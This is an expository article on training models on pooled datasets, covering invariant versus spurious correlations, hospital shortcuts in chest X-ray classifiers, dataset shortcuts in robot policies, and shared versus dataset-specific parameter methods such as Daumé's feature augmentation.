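# Learning from pooled datasets: shared and dataset-specific parameters, and when spurious correlations are learned

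## Pooled datasets and the relations a model learns from them

Machine-learning models are often trained on several datasets combined. For example, one hospital rarely has enough scans to train a medical classifier, so researchers pool scans from several hospitals and fit one model to them all. The hospitals differ in their patients, machines and record-keeping. Some relations between scan and diagnosis hold at every hospital, while others exist only because of how one hospital gathered its scans or because of the pooling itself. Researchers in statistics and machine learning disagree about how to train on such data so that the model relies on the relations that hold everywhere.

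Suppose two hospitals, A and B, each contribute 1,000 scans. A is a referral centre where 800 of the patients have the disease, and B screens the general public and has 100 patients with it. The hospitals use scanners from different makers, and each scanner leaves its own faint texture in the image. The disease also tends to produce a shadow, which appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals. A classifier could then use either of two simple rules: call a patient ill if the shadow is there, or call a patient ill if the texture is that of A's scanner.

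| Patients | Scans | Shadow rule correct | Texture rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, hospital A | 800 | 80% | 100% |
| Healthy, hospital A | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| Ill, hospital B | 100 | 80% | 0% |
| Healthy, hospital B | 900 | 80% | 100% |
| All | 2,000 | 80% | 85% |

A training procedure that minimizes errors over all 2,000 scans selects the texture rule. Adding the shadow would not reduce the errors further, since no rule based on shadow and texture gets more than 1,700 scans right. Within each hospital, however, every scan has the same texture, so texture does not help identify which patients are ill. The relation between texture and disease arises only from combining the two datasets.

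The numbers above are invented, but real datasets do contain such traces. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports that tissue processing, staining and scanners vary between pathology centres and leave marks that a model can use instead of the biology. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) describe a chest X-ray study in which the mark was a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image.

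### Environments, pooled training and subgroups

An environment is a dataset in the pooled training data, or a source of that data with its own distribution. Hospitals A and B are two environments. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) also count different times, measuring conditions and outside interventions as environments. Many other authors call an environment a "domain", "site" or "centre".

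Pooled training, whose technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), fits one model to minimise the average loss over all the data. The loss ℓ measures how bad a single prediction is. If environment *e* supplies *n*ₑ examples and *N* is the total, pooled training picks the model

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\big(f(x_i^e),\,y_i^e\big).$$

The environments enter this formula only through their sizes, so a hospital with ten times as many scans counts ten times as much. Researchers often go further and shuffle the data before they start. For example, the handwritten digits in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the dataset mixed the writers evenly between the training and test sets. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys information about how the data change from one source to the next, which could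 distinguish a stable relation from an accident of how the data were collected.

A subgroup is a set of examples that share an attribute and often a label. The first four rows of the table are subgroups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) forms one subgroup for each pairing of attribute and label, and the attribute need not be related to the source of the data. In one of the paper's tasks, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute is whether there is a negation word such as "never". Crowdworkers tended to use these words when they wrote contradictions, so contradictions without one are a separate subgroup.

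Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. The texture rule has an average accuracy of 85% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%, while the shadow rule has 80% on both. Which rule is better depends on which measure matters more, and a hospital whose mix of patients differs from the pool has good reason to care about the worst group.

Many modern models have more parameters than training examples and can get every training example right, which *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) calls interpolation. Training accuracy then no longer helps show which feature a model relies on. A model that relies on the texture and memorises the 300 exceptions has 100% training accuracy in all four subgroups, and so does a model that relies on the shadow and memorises its own exceptions. Their accuracy differs only on new patients.

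### How datasets differ

Write X for the input and Y for the label. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, uses these factors to classify differences between datasets. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y|X) stays fixed. Label shift is a change in P(Y), how common each label is, while P(X|Y) stays fixed. Concept drift, or concept shift, is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between input and label.

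Label shift changes P(Y|X) as well as P(Y). The shadow is equally common among ill patients at both hospitals, and equally common among healthy patients at both. But 640 of the 680 patients with a shadow at A are ill (94%), compared with 80 of 260 at B (31%), so the same scan supports different conclusions at each hospital. If the disease rate at a new hospital is known, an analyst can correct for this by reweighting the training examples or recalibrating the model's probabilities.

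Real sites can differ by even more than A and B. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* uses breast images from three sources. Of the cases, 36 of 78 were malignant at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in the iCAD dataset. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. The study compared the sites but did not pool them. If Emory and iCAD were pooled, a rule based only on the source, labelling every Emory case benign and every iCAD case malignant, would be right on 523 of 552 cases.

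Each kind of difference can come from the population or from how people collected the data. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives examples of both, which fit the three kinds of shift roughly as follows.

| What differs | Because of the population | Because of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | age, sex, diet, genetics | scanner, resolution, protocol; discarding poor images |
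| How common each label is | true disease rate | admission and recruitment rules; balancing cases against controls |
| Relation between input and label | the disease shows itself differently in the body | grading policy, experience of the annotators; selection on image and label together |

It is often impossible to tell from the data alone which column applies. A's disease rate of 80% might be the actual rate in the district, or the study might have recruited four patients for every healthy volunteer. A model for use at A should take the rate into account in the first case but not in the second, because a rate produced by recruitment doesn't apply outside the study.

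The effect of selecting data depends on what the selection is based on. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of estimating tumour volume from CT images. If researchers discard noisy images, the mix of images changes but P(Y|X) does not, so the relation they learn remains valid. If their choice also depends on tumour volume, P(Y|X) changes. Selecting on both image and label can even create a relation that doesn't exist in the population. For example, if pacemakers and a lung disease are unrelated in the population, but an archive keeps only scans that show a pacemaker or come from patients with the disease, then every patient in the archive without a pacemaker has the disease.

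### Invariant, spurious and causal

An invariant relation between features and label is the same in every environment considered, including those not seen in training. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) formally define a set of features S as invariant if the distribution of the label Y given S is the same in every environment of a stated set. A spurious relation helps prediction in the training data but changes or reverses in other environments or subgroups. Theoretical work often assumes that the invariant and spurious parts of the input can be cleanly separated. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), for instance, splits the input space into two perpendicular parts, one invariant and one spurious, and the learner must find the invariant part.

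A correlation that is "spurious" in this sense still exists in the data. The texture rule gets 85% of the pooled scans right, and it would do as well on new patients from the same two hospitals in the same proportions. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of cows, which are mostly photographed in green pastures. Green is good evidence of a cow in those photographs, but it doesn't help identify a cow on a beach.

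Statisticians instead call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, which on a common view means that changing one variable would not change the other. The two usages can differ on whether a given correlation is spurious. Bell and Wang point out that the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither affects the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, but it is stable and one could use it to predict tides. Of the 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations that Bell and Wang surveyed, 12 relied on a causal definition and 126 on whether a correlation generalises to unseen data. They also found that authors rarely state which data it should generalise to.

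That omission matters because a relation is invariant only over a particular set of environments. In hospitals A and B, each texture occurs in only one hospital, so the share of ill patients among scans with A's texture is 80% wherever that texture appears. The texture therefore passes the formal test over the set {A, B}. The shadow fails it because it indicates a 94% chance of disease in one hospital and 31% in the other. The texture also fails if we add a third hospital with A's scanner and B's patients, while the shadow passes if we include only hospitals with equal disease rates. The shadow also satisfies a different invariance, that of P(X|Y), even over {A, B}.

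Widening the set of environments to include every conceivable one does not help. Jiang and Veitch (2022) observe in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* that for any predictor, one can construct an environment in which it does badly. One therefore has to specify which changes between environments are possible.

Causal knowledge is one way to identify relations that hold across environments. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from the fact that the distribution of a label given all its direct causes is invariant, meaning that it stays the same under interventions on variables other than the label. But an invariant relation need not be causal. If all the environments are identical, every relation is invariant across them. An effect of the label can also be among the variables that give an invariant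 relation, as long as nothing in the environments changes how the label produces that effect.

Kühne and colleagues give an example from insurance where this distinction matters. An insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features, which affect the risk, and its colour, which is only correlated with the risk. Colour might predict claims equally well in every dataset the insurer owns. But once customers learn how the insurer sets premiums, some will choose a different colour, which will lower their premium but not their risk. These customers form a new environment, and the relation between colour and claims is not invariant across a set of environments that includes this one.

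In diagnosis, the image is often an effect of what the label records. To identify such cases, Castro and colleagues propose asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had edited the image beforehand. Such an edit would change a radiologist's outline of a tumour, so there the image causes the label. It would not change a biopsy result, because the disease causes both the result and the look of the scan, and researchers call this kind of task anticausal. With a biopsy label, a model restricted to the label's causes could use no part of the image, since even the shadow is an effect of the disease. Jiang and Veitch therefore consider only environments that differ in the distribution of a hidden common cause, and under that restriction some effects of the label can support an invariant predictor. However, *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*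 (2022) cautions that in anticausal problems no single predictor is generally best in every environment, because the frequency of the label can change, as it did in the shadow example.

### Four views and where they part

Pooled training fits one model to all the data and relies on its amount and variety to favour relations that hold widely. The decomposition view, as presented in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2020), splits the model into shared parameters, meant to hold the invariant relations, and dataset-specific parameters, meant to hold what is peculiar to each source. Invariant learning restricts the model to relations that are stable across the datasets. Its most prominent method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.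 Rebalancing, the approach of Sagawa and colleagues, changes how much each subgroup counts in training, so that good results on a large subgroup cannot make up for bad ones on a small one.

The views differ on three questions. One is whether the datasets differ enough to reveal what is spurious. A and B do not reveal that the texture is spurious, because neither hospital has the other's scanner. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a milder case, in which photographs of cows come from Ireland, where most stand on grass, and from India, where many more stand in city streets. Here the background varies, and the question becomes how many such sources a learner needs and how different they must be.

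Another question is which guarantees still hold when a subgroup is small. B supplies only 100 ill patients, and a model that interpolates can memorise all of them without learning what they have in common. A theorem that assumes unlimited data from every environment may be of little use in this case.

The last question is what happens on real data, where several kinds of shift usually occur together and the researcher has no list of the environments in which the model will be used.

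## Training one model on all the data

Pooled training is the default in machine learning and has several advantages. More examples let a model estimate every relation more precisely, which matters most when a disease is rare. For instance, only about 1,500 of the 113,000 images in the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) chest X-ray collection are labeled "pneumonia", and a second hospital supplies more pneumonia images. Because the second hospital has different patients and machines, its images also add variation in how the same disease looks. If the model will be used at both hospitals, training on both makes the training data more representative of its future patients. Pooled training also works when nobody recorded which dataset each example came from.

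Training on pooled data tends to improve average performance. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who trained a model on X-rays from two sources and tested it on images from both. Its average accuracy was higher than that of a model trained on either source alone. But average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls for one subgroup.

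### How pooling creates a spurious relation

Suppose an X-ray contains some evidence of disease Z, such as a shadow, and enough of the scanner's traces to reveal the hospital H. Suppose also that the disease looks the same at every hospital, so that P(Z|Y,H) = P(Z|Y). Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid Z,H)}{P(Y=0\mid Z,H)}=\log\frac{P(Z\mid Y=1)}{P(Z\mid Y=0)}+\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid H)}{P(Y=0\mid H)}.$$

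The first term on the right is the evidence in the image, and the second is the log prior odds, which depend only on how common the disease is at that hospital. When all the training data come from one hospital, the second term is constant, so the model can represent it without using the image. With data from two hospitals that have different disease rates, the term varies from image to image, and a model that can recognise the hospital lowers its average loss by doing so.

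Compton and colleagues give the rate of pneumonia as 6.82% in MIMIC, a collection of 243,000 X-rays from a Boston hospital, and 1.31% in NIH. The prior odds are 0.073 and 0.013, so knowing only the hospital changes the odds of pneumonia about 5.5-fold. The table shows the likelihood ratio P(Z|Y=1)/P(Z|Y=0) that the image must exceed for a diagnosis by an ideal model, which diagnoses pneumonia when its probability exceeds 50%.

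| Model | Patient at MIMIC | Patient at NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on MIMIC only | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Trained on both, cannot recognise the hospital | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| Trained on both, recognises the hospital | 13.7 | 75.3 |

An NIH patient with pneumonia might have an X-ray with a likelihood ratio of 40. A model trained on MIMIC alone would diagnose this patient correctly. A model trained on both MIMIC and NIH data would miss the pneumonia if it recognised the hospital, even though the added data came from that hospital.

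The model in the last row still has the highest average accuracy of the three on the pooled population. Predicting pneumonia less readily at NIH is also defensible if the disease really is rarer there and will remain so, but not if the low rate results from how patients were recruited or if another hospital with a different disease rate buys the same scanner.

### What happened with real chest X-rays

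Compton and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way, using MIMIC, NIH, CheXpert (192,000 images) and PadChest (100,000). They trained neural networks to answer nine yes-or-no questions: whether the patient has each of seven conditions, whether any of the seven is present, and whether the radiologist found nothing. For every question and every ordered pair of hospitals, they compared a model trained on the first hospital's data with a model trained on data from both. They tested the models on four subgroups of images, the positive and negative cases from each hospital.

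Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. This was a favourable test for pooling, since the added images came from the same hospital as half of the test subgroups. When Compton and colleagues cut the combined dataset to the size of the first hospital's, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons, so part of the benefit of pooling comes from having more images. Accuracy still improved in the other 49%, and they think this is probably because the combined data are more varied and closer to the test data.

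If the hospital shortcut caused the declines, accuracy should rise for the patients it classifies correctly (the ill at the hospital with more disease and the healthy at the other) and fall for everyone else. Compton and colleagues found both changes in 37 of the 47 declines. This is fairly good evidence that the shortcut was responsible, because the most obvious alternative would produce a different pattern. Adding a hospital with little disease makes illness rarer in the pool, so a model that couldn't tell the hospitals apart would diagnose illness less often, as in the second row of the table. It would then do worse on ill patients and better on healthy ones at both hospitals.

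They also report that in 44 of the 47 declines, the shortcut gives the wrong answer for the worst subgroup. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because the same was true in 92 of all 108 comparisons, including most of those where pooling helped.

The networks had the information they needed to use the shortcut. Compton and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the internal representations of networks trained only to predict disease. The classifier identified the hospital almost perfectly, even between hospitals that were not in the network's training data. The same representations gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease. In another test, a network was given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image. It distinguished MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy, and it picked the right hospital out of four 73% of the time. A representation can contain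 information that the final prediction ignores, so these tests don't show that the models used the shortcut.

The outcome varied a lot between diseases. Worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) improved with almost every added dataset, while for pneumonia it rarely improved and often fell sharply. The prior odds can't explain this, because they differ more between hospitals for cardiomegaly than for pneumonia. Cardiomegaly affects 17.05% of patients in MIMIC and 2.51% in NIH, an eightfold difference in odds. Compton and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how easy the disease is to see. Median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia. In terms of the equation, the hospital has more influence on the prediction when the evidence in the image is too weak to outweigh the prior odds. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers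 did not test it directly, and they mention that hospitals might also have labelled the same disease differently.

For most diseases, the decline was worse when the added dataset had a lower disease rate than the original. Predictions from a regression on the ratio of the two rates, with separate terms for each disease, had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes. This matches the derivation, in which performance falls for ill patients at the low-rate hospital.

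### Equalising the disease rates

To remove the difference in prior odds, Compton and colleagues discarded healthy patients at the hospital with the lower disease rate until both rates matched. This simple form of rebalancing mostly worked here. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the two-hospital model had lower worst-group accuracy than the one-hospital model.

| Added dataset | Declines without balancing | Declines with balancing |
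|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 37% | 30% |
| MIMIC | 33% | 11% |
| NIH | 59% | 22% |
| PadChest | 44% | 15% |

Balancing improved on the unbalanced pool in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had done harm. The balanced model also beat the model trained on one hospital in 33 of those 45 cases. In the other 12, leaving out the second hospital would still have been better.

Balancing was less effective where pooling had already helped. It lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of those 61 cases, probably because it discards so much data. Raising NIH's pneumonia rate to MIMIC's, for example, would require discarding about 91,000 of NIH's 113,000 images. When the researchers held training set size fixed, balancing did harm in 16% of all comparisons, compared with 27% otherwise.

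Lost data may not be the only problem. Compton and colleagues cite theoretical work by Puli and colleagues (2022), which shows that balancing can fail when the image does not fully reveal the hospital. For example, suppose a hazy patch can come either from the disease or from one hospital's scanner. Even if both hospitals have the same disease rate, haze is stronger evidence of disease at the hospital whose scanner doesn't produce it. Disease and hospital are then unrelated overall but related among hazy images, so a model can still predict disease better by inferring the hospital. The X-ray results give this explanation some support, because balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), and the representations learned for that label were the least informative about the hospital, which could be identified from them 93% of the time instead of 99%.

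These experiments used one network architecture and at most two hospitals at a time. Compton and colleagues also decided when to stop training based on overall performance rather than worst-group accuracy. A training procedure better suited to pooled data might have produced fewer declines, so the 43% is best read as the risk of adding a dataset and changing nothing else.

### Robot datasets that share almost nothing

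The four X-ray collections contain the same diseases, but pooled robotics datasets often have no tasks in common, so recognising the dataset reveals much more about the right answer. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes from many separate projects. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks occur in more than one of its datasets.

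A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a Coke can instead. Within OXE, the spoon task occurs in the Bridge dataset and the can task only in the RT-1 dataset. Xing and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned to choose a task from how the scene looked and to ignore the instruction.

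To explain how this happens, they model the pool as an equal mixture of two sub-datasets. Let u be a factor that matters for the task, such as the target object, and v one that doesn't, such as the camera position. Within each sub-dataset, u and v are independent. The two sub-datasets share no values of either factor.

The model measures variety by entropy, written H. A factor with 2, 4 or 16 equally likely values has an entropy of 1, 2 or 4 bits. Mutual information, written I(u,v), is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. The camera position reveals which sub-dataset an example belongs to, which is 1 bit, and it reveals nothing further about the object. So I(u,v) = 1. The entropy of u in the pool is the average of its entropies in the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for which sub-dataset it is, and the same holds for v. Dividing the mutual information by the average entropy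 of the two factors gives

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where C is the sum of four entropies, those of u and v within each sub-dataset. It measures how varied the sub-datasets are internally.

If each sub-dataset has a single object and a single camera position, then C = 0 and the ratio is 1. The camera position determines the object, so a policy can pick the right object without using the instruction. If each has 16 equally common objects and 16 equally common camera positions, then C = 16 and the ratio is 0.2. The camera position still identifies the sub-dataset, but this only narrows the choice from 32 objects to 16, so the policy must also learn to use the instruction. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, so variety within the sub-datasets makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't remove it.

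Overlap between the sub-datasets can remove it. Xing and colleagues give a bound for this case,

$$\bar I(u,v)\le 1-\frac{C}{C+4-K},$$

where K measures the overlap. To get K, one takes the share of examples in each sub-dataset whose value of u also occurs in the other, does the same for v, and adds up the four shares. K ranges from 0 to 4, and at K = 4 the bound is zero.

This bound can't be right in general, because two sub-datasets can contain the same values in different proportions. Suppose u and v each have two values, and the first value of each occurs in 80% of one sub-dataset and 20% of the other. All the values overlap, so the bound is zero. But the two first values occur together in 34% of the pooled examples, compared with 25% if u and v were independent. The remaining link is weak, at about 0.1 bits, so overlap still helps a good deal. Removing the link entirely also requires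 at least one factor to have the same proportions in both sub-datasets. The X-ray collections don't meet this requirement, because every hospital has both ill and healthy patients but in different proportions.

Xing and colleagues then tested their account in LIBERO, a simulated environment in which a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate. In training, they paired each of two ranges of camera positions with its own set of bowl positions, and at test time they swapped the pairings. They varied how wide each camera range was, how far apart the two ranges were, and how many bowl positions each sub-dataset had. All three policies they tested initially relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded on the swapped pairings. All three had some successes when the camera ranges were wider or closer together. More bowl positions helped the two policies that read instructions but not the third, which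 works from images alone. One of the policies, π0, relied on the shortcut even though it had already trained on large robot datasets.

Adding variety did not always help. When the researchers raised the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position, one policy's success on swapped pairings of camera and task fell to zero. Camera and task were no longer independent within a sub-dataset, so the pool was in effect ten small datasets with one task each.

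Two fixes were also tested on a real robot arm. Its training data linked one instruction to the left camera and another to the right, so the robot could choose its task from the camera view and ignore the instruction. One fix added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. The other used an image-generation model to produce a view of each scene from the opposite camera. People watched videos of the trials and scored how far the robot followed this shortcut, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (clearly).

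| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object seen by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

With only ten trials per condition, the difference between the two fixes may be chance. The improvement over the original data is less likely to be. The third object never appeared in the test instructions, yet the policy learned from it that the camera does not determine the task. When more data can still be collected, a modest amount that connects two datasets may be more useful than a large amount that resembles only one of them.

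### When pooled regression gives weight to a spurious variable

For linear regression, there is an exact condition for when pooling goes wrong. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, assume that in every environment *e*

$$y^{(e)}=\beta^{*\top}x^{(e)}+\varepsilon^{(e)},\qquad \mathbb E\big[\varepsilon^{(e)}\mid x^{(e)}_{S^*}\big]=0.$$

Here S* is the set of variables with a non-zero coefficient in β*, and both S* and β* are the same in every dataset. The noise ε is the part of y that the invariant relation does not explain. Variables outside S* may correlate with this noise. For example, if a classifier uses the shape of an animal's back to distinguish camels from cows, background colour will help it correct some of its remaining errors. In a single dataset, least squares gives such a variable a non-zero coefficient because that reduces the error.

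In a pool, what counts is the average over datasets. Jia and Bradic (2026), in *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data*, define a variable x_j as a pooled linear spurious variable if

$$\sum_e \omega^{(e)}\,\mathbb E\big[x_j^{(e)}\varepsilon^{(e)}\big]\neq 0,$$

where ω⁽ᵉ⁾ is the weight of dataset *e*. In ordinary pooled training this is the dataset's share of the examples. With unlimited data, pooled least squares arrives at the coefficients

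$$\beta_{\text{pool}}=\beta^*+\bar\Sigma^{-1}\sum_e \omega^{(e)}\,\mathbb E\big[x^{(e)}\varepsilon^{(e)}\big],\qquad \bar\Sigma=\sum_e\omega^{(e)}\,\mathbb E\big[x^{(e)}x^{(e)\top}\big].$$

It therefore recovers β* exactly when no variable in the pool is spurious in this sense.

In the best case for pooling, a variable's average product with the noise is 0.3 in one dataset and −0.3 in another of the same size. The two cancel, so pooling removes a bias that either dataset would have had alone. But if the first dataset is three times as large, the weighted sum is 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15, and a bias remains, so the result depends on the datasets' relative sizes. In Fan and colleagues' example of two photograph collections, 60% of the camels stand on sand in one and 90% in the other. If cows mostly stand on grass in both, sand is associated with camels in both, and the correlations do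 not cancel. Jia and Bradic likewise expect that spurious effects will not cancel in general.

The bias also spreads to other variables through the matrix Σ̄⁻¹. For example, suppose a genuine variable has a true coefficient of 1 and a spurious one has a true coefficient of 0. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the spurious variable's weighted product with the noise is 0.2. Pooled regression then gives the spurious variable a coefficient of 0.27 and lowers the genuine variable's coefficient to 0.87, and more data from the same sources in the same proportions will not change either number.

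This linear model doesn't cover the hospital shortcut, because it assumes that the noise has a mean of zero in every environment. Under that assumption, the product of the noise and a variable that is constant within each dataset, such as a scanner's texture, averages zero, so the variable is not spurious by this definition. The X-ray collections violate the assumption, because the same evidence of disease implies different probabilities of disease at different hospitals. Pooling can therefore fail either because a feature correlates with the noise within the datasets or because base rates differ between them, and a remedy for one problem may not fix the other.

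### Training on one dataset at a time

The regression formula gives the point where the average loss is lowest, but training may not reach that point. Models usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. Researchers normally shuffle the data first, so each batch contains examples from many sources. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, prove that in one setting, drawing each batch from a single source can prevent the model from learning a spurious signal that it would learn from shuffled batches. This works without adding a penalty for spurious features to the loss function.

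The setting is matrix sensing, in which the learner must recover an unknown matrix from weighted sums of its entries. In environment *e* the response is

$$y=\langle X,A^*\rangle+\langle X,A^{(e)}\rangle,$$

where ⟨X,A⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of X and A and adding up the results. A* is the invariant signal. A⁽ᵉ⁾ is the spurious signal, which changes between environments but does not average out to zero. The model represents its estimate as UUᵀ and starts with U close to zero. Xu and colleagues prove that training on large shuffled batches approaches A* plus the average of the spurious signals, much as pooled regression would. With one-environment batches and a suitably large step size, training approaches A* alone.

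This happens because growth in this model is multiplicative. Early in training, each step multiplies the part of U that corresponds to a signal by roughly 1 + ηs, where η is the step size and s is the signal's strength in the current batch. Suppose the invariant signal has strength 1 in both environments, while the spurious one has strength 9 in one and −7 in the other, so its average is also 1. With η = 0.05, the two procedures give the following result.

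- In shuffled batches, the spurious signal has its average strength of 1. Both signals grow by a factor of 1.05 per step, about 130-fold in 100 steps, and the model learns both.
- In one-environment batches, the invariant signal still grows by 1.05 per step. The spurious part is multiplied by 1.45 in one environment and by 0.65 in the other. The product is 0.94, so after 50 batches from each environment the spurious part has shrunk to about 5% of its initial size.

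A gain of 45% doesn't make up for a loss of 35%, even though the average of the two changes is positive. This is also why the step must be large. With η = 0.005, the factors are 1.045 and 0.965, their product is slightly above 1, and the spurious part grows. The environments must also differ enough, because if the strengths were 2 and 0, no step size would make the spurious part shrink. In simulations with η = 0.05 and strengths of 1 + M and 1 − M, Xu and colleagues found that the spurious signal began to disappear at around M = 5.

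This is a substantive defense of standard training. It also supports Arjovsky and colleagues' objection to shuffling, because ordinary gradient descent benefits here from the differences between sources only if the batches keep the sources separate. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why models sometimes make robust predictions without a special method for invariance.

It is unclear how far the result extends. The proof assumes that the invariant and spurious signals occupy nearly perpendicular directions and that training stops after a limited number of steps. With the proof's constants, a step size can satisfy both of the theorem's limits only if the spurious signal in some environment is more than 1,500 times as strong as the invariant one. The simulations show that far smaller differences can be enough, so this requirement is probably much stricter than necessary,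 but the theorem guarantees nothing for differences of ordinary size. Xu and colleagues extend the analysis to a small two-layer neural network with squared activations, using a modified algorithm that requires the overall signal strength in each environment as an input. They have no proof for small shuffled batches, and in their simulation of that case, training was unstable and stayed far from both the invariant and the pooled solution.

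Drawing each batch from a single environment also requires a record of where each example came from, unless the data arrive one source at a time. Not needing that record is one of the practical advantages of pooling.

The mechanism would probably not remove the hospital shortcut either, because it relies on a spurious signal that pushes the model in opposite directions in different environments, and the hospitals push it in the same direction. Suppose 80% of patients are ill in the invented hospital A and 10% in the invented hospital B, and a feature is +1 for A's scanner texture and −1 for B's. Training on a batch from A raises the feature's weight, because most patients are ill and the feature is positive. Training on a batch from B also raises it, because most patients are healthy and the feature is negative.

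## Splitting the model into shared and dataset-specific parameters

A pooled model learns to recognise the hospital from the scanner texture because it has no other way to represent the difference in disease rates. If the model is also given the hospital's name during training, it can have a separate parameter for each hospital, and the shared parameters no longer need to encode the difference in disease rates. According to the decomposition view, a model should therefore represent the differences between datasets explicitly.

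At the invented hospitals A and B, the log odds of disease are 1.39 and −2.20. A model can match both without any weight on the texture by adding a separate constant, or intercept, to the scores of each hospital's scans. But the texture feature is again +1 at A and −1 at B, so a single intercept of −0.405 and a texture weight of 1.792 give the same scores. Both solutions therefore fit the training data equally well.

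Which solution the model learns depends on regularisation, the penalty on large parameters that most training procedures add to the loss. Suppose the procedure penalises the squared texture weight and each hospital's squared deviation from a common intercept equally. The exact fit with the smallest penalty then assigns two thirds of the difference to the texture, because one texture weight serves both hospitals while separate intercepts require two deviations. If the deviations are not penalised, the texture weight is zero. Giving a model dataset-specific parameters is therefore not enough to keep a spurious relation out of the shared ones, since the penalty may still be smaller when the shared parameters encode it.

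### Additive splits

An early version of the split changes only the features. Given K datasets, *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé, 2009) makes K + 1 copies of every feature: a general copy, which is active in every dataset, and one copy per dataset, which is zero outside that dataset. Daumé's example is labelling words by part of speech. "The" is a determiner in any text, so the model can learn this through the general copy. "Monitor" is more often a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and a noun in reviews of computer hardware, so its dataset-specific copies can have opposite weights.

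*Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) rewrites the method as a split of the parameters themselves. The classifier for dataset *i* is wᵢ = w_g + vᵢ, a general part plus a specific part. If training penalises the squares of all these weights equally, then for any given set of dataset classifiers the cheapest general part is

$$w_g=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i,$$

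which is their average, scaled down. A spurious relation that is positive on average therefore stays in the general part. This matters little for Daumé's purpose, which is to do well on a known target dataset with some labelled examples, where the model uses both parts.

The method worked well when the datasets differed a lot. In one test, Daumé had 950,028 training examples from the *Wall Street Journal* and 11,264 from biomedical abstracts. The error rate on biomedical text was 5.43% for pooled training, 4.15% for training on the biomedical examples alone and 3.61% for the split model. On eight sections of the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts, the split model did rather poorly. In one section its error rate was 4.89%, compared with 3.14% for pooling. Daumé's explanation is that these sections resembled the other data so closely that separate parameters helped little.

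Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, wanted a shared part that works alone on datasets nobody has seen. They therefore require both the shared weights w and the combined weights w + Δᵢ to classify the training images:

$$\min_{w,\Delta}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\|\Delta_i\|^2+\sum_i\sum_j\Big[C_1\,\ell\big(w;x^i_j,y^i_j\big)+C_2\,\ell\big(w+\Delta_i;x^i_j,y^i_j\big)\Big].$$

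The constants C₁ and C₂ weight the two losses, and λ controls how far each dataset's combined classifier may differ from the shared one. At λ = 0 there is no penalty for differing. As λ grows, the dataset-specific parts shrink toward zero and the method approaches pooled training.

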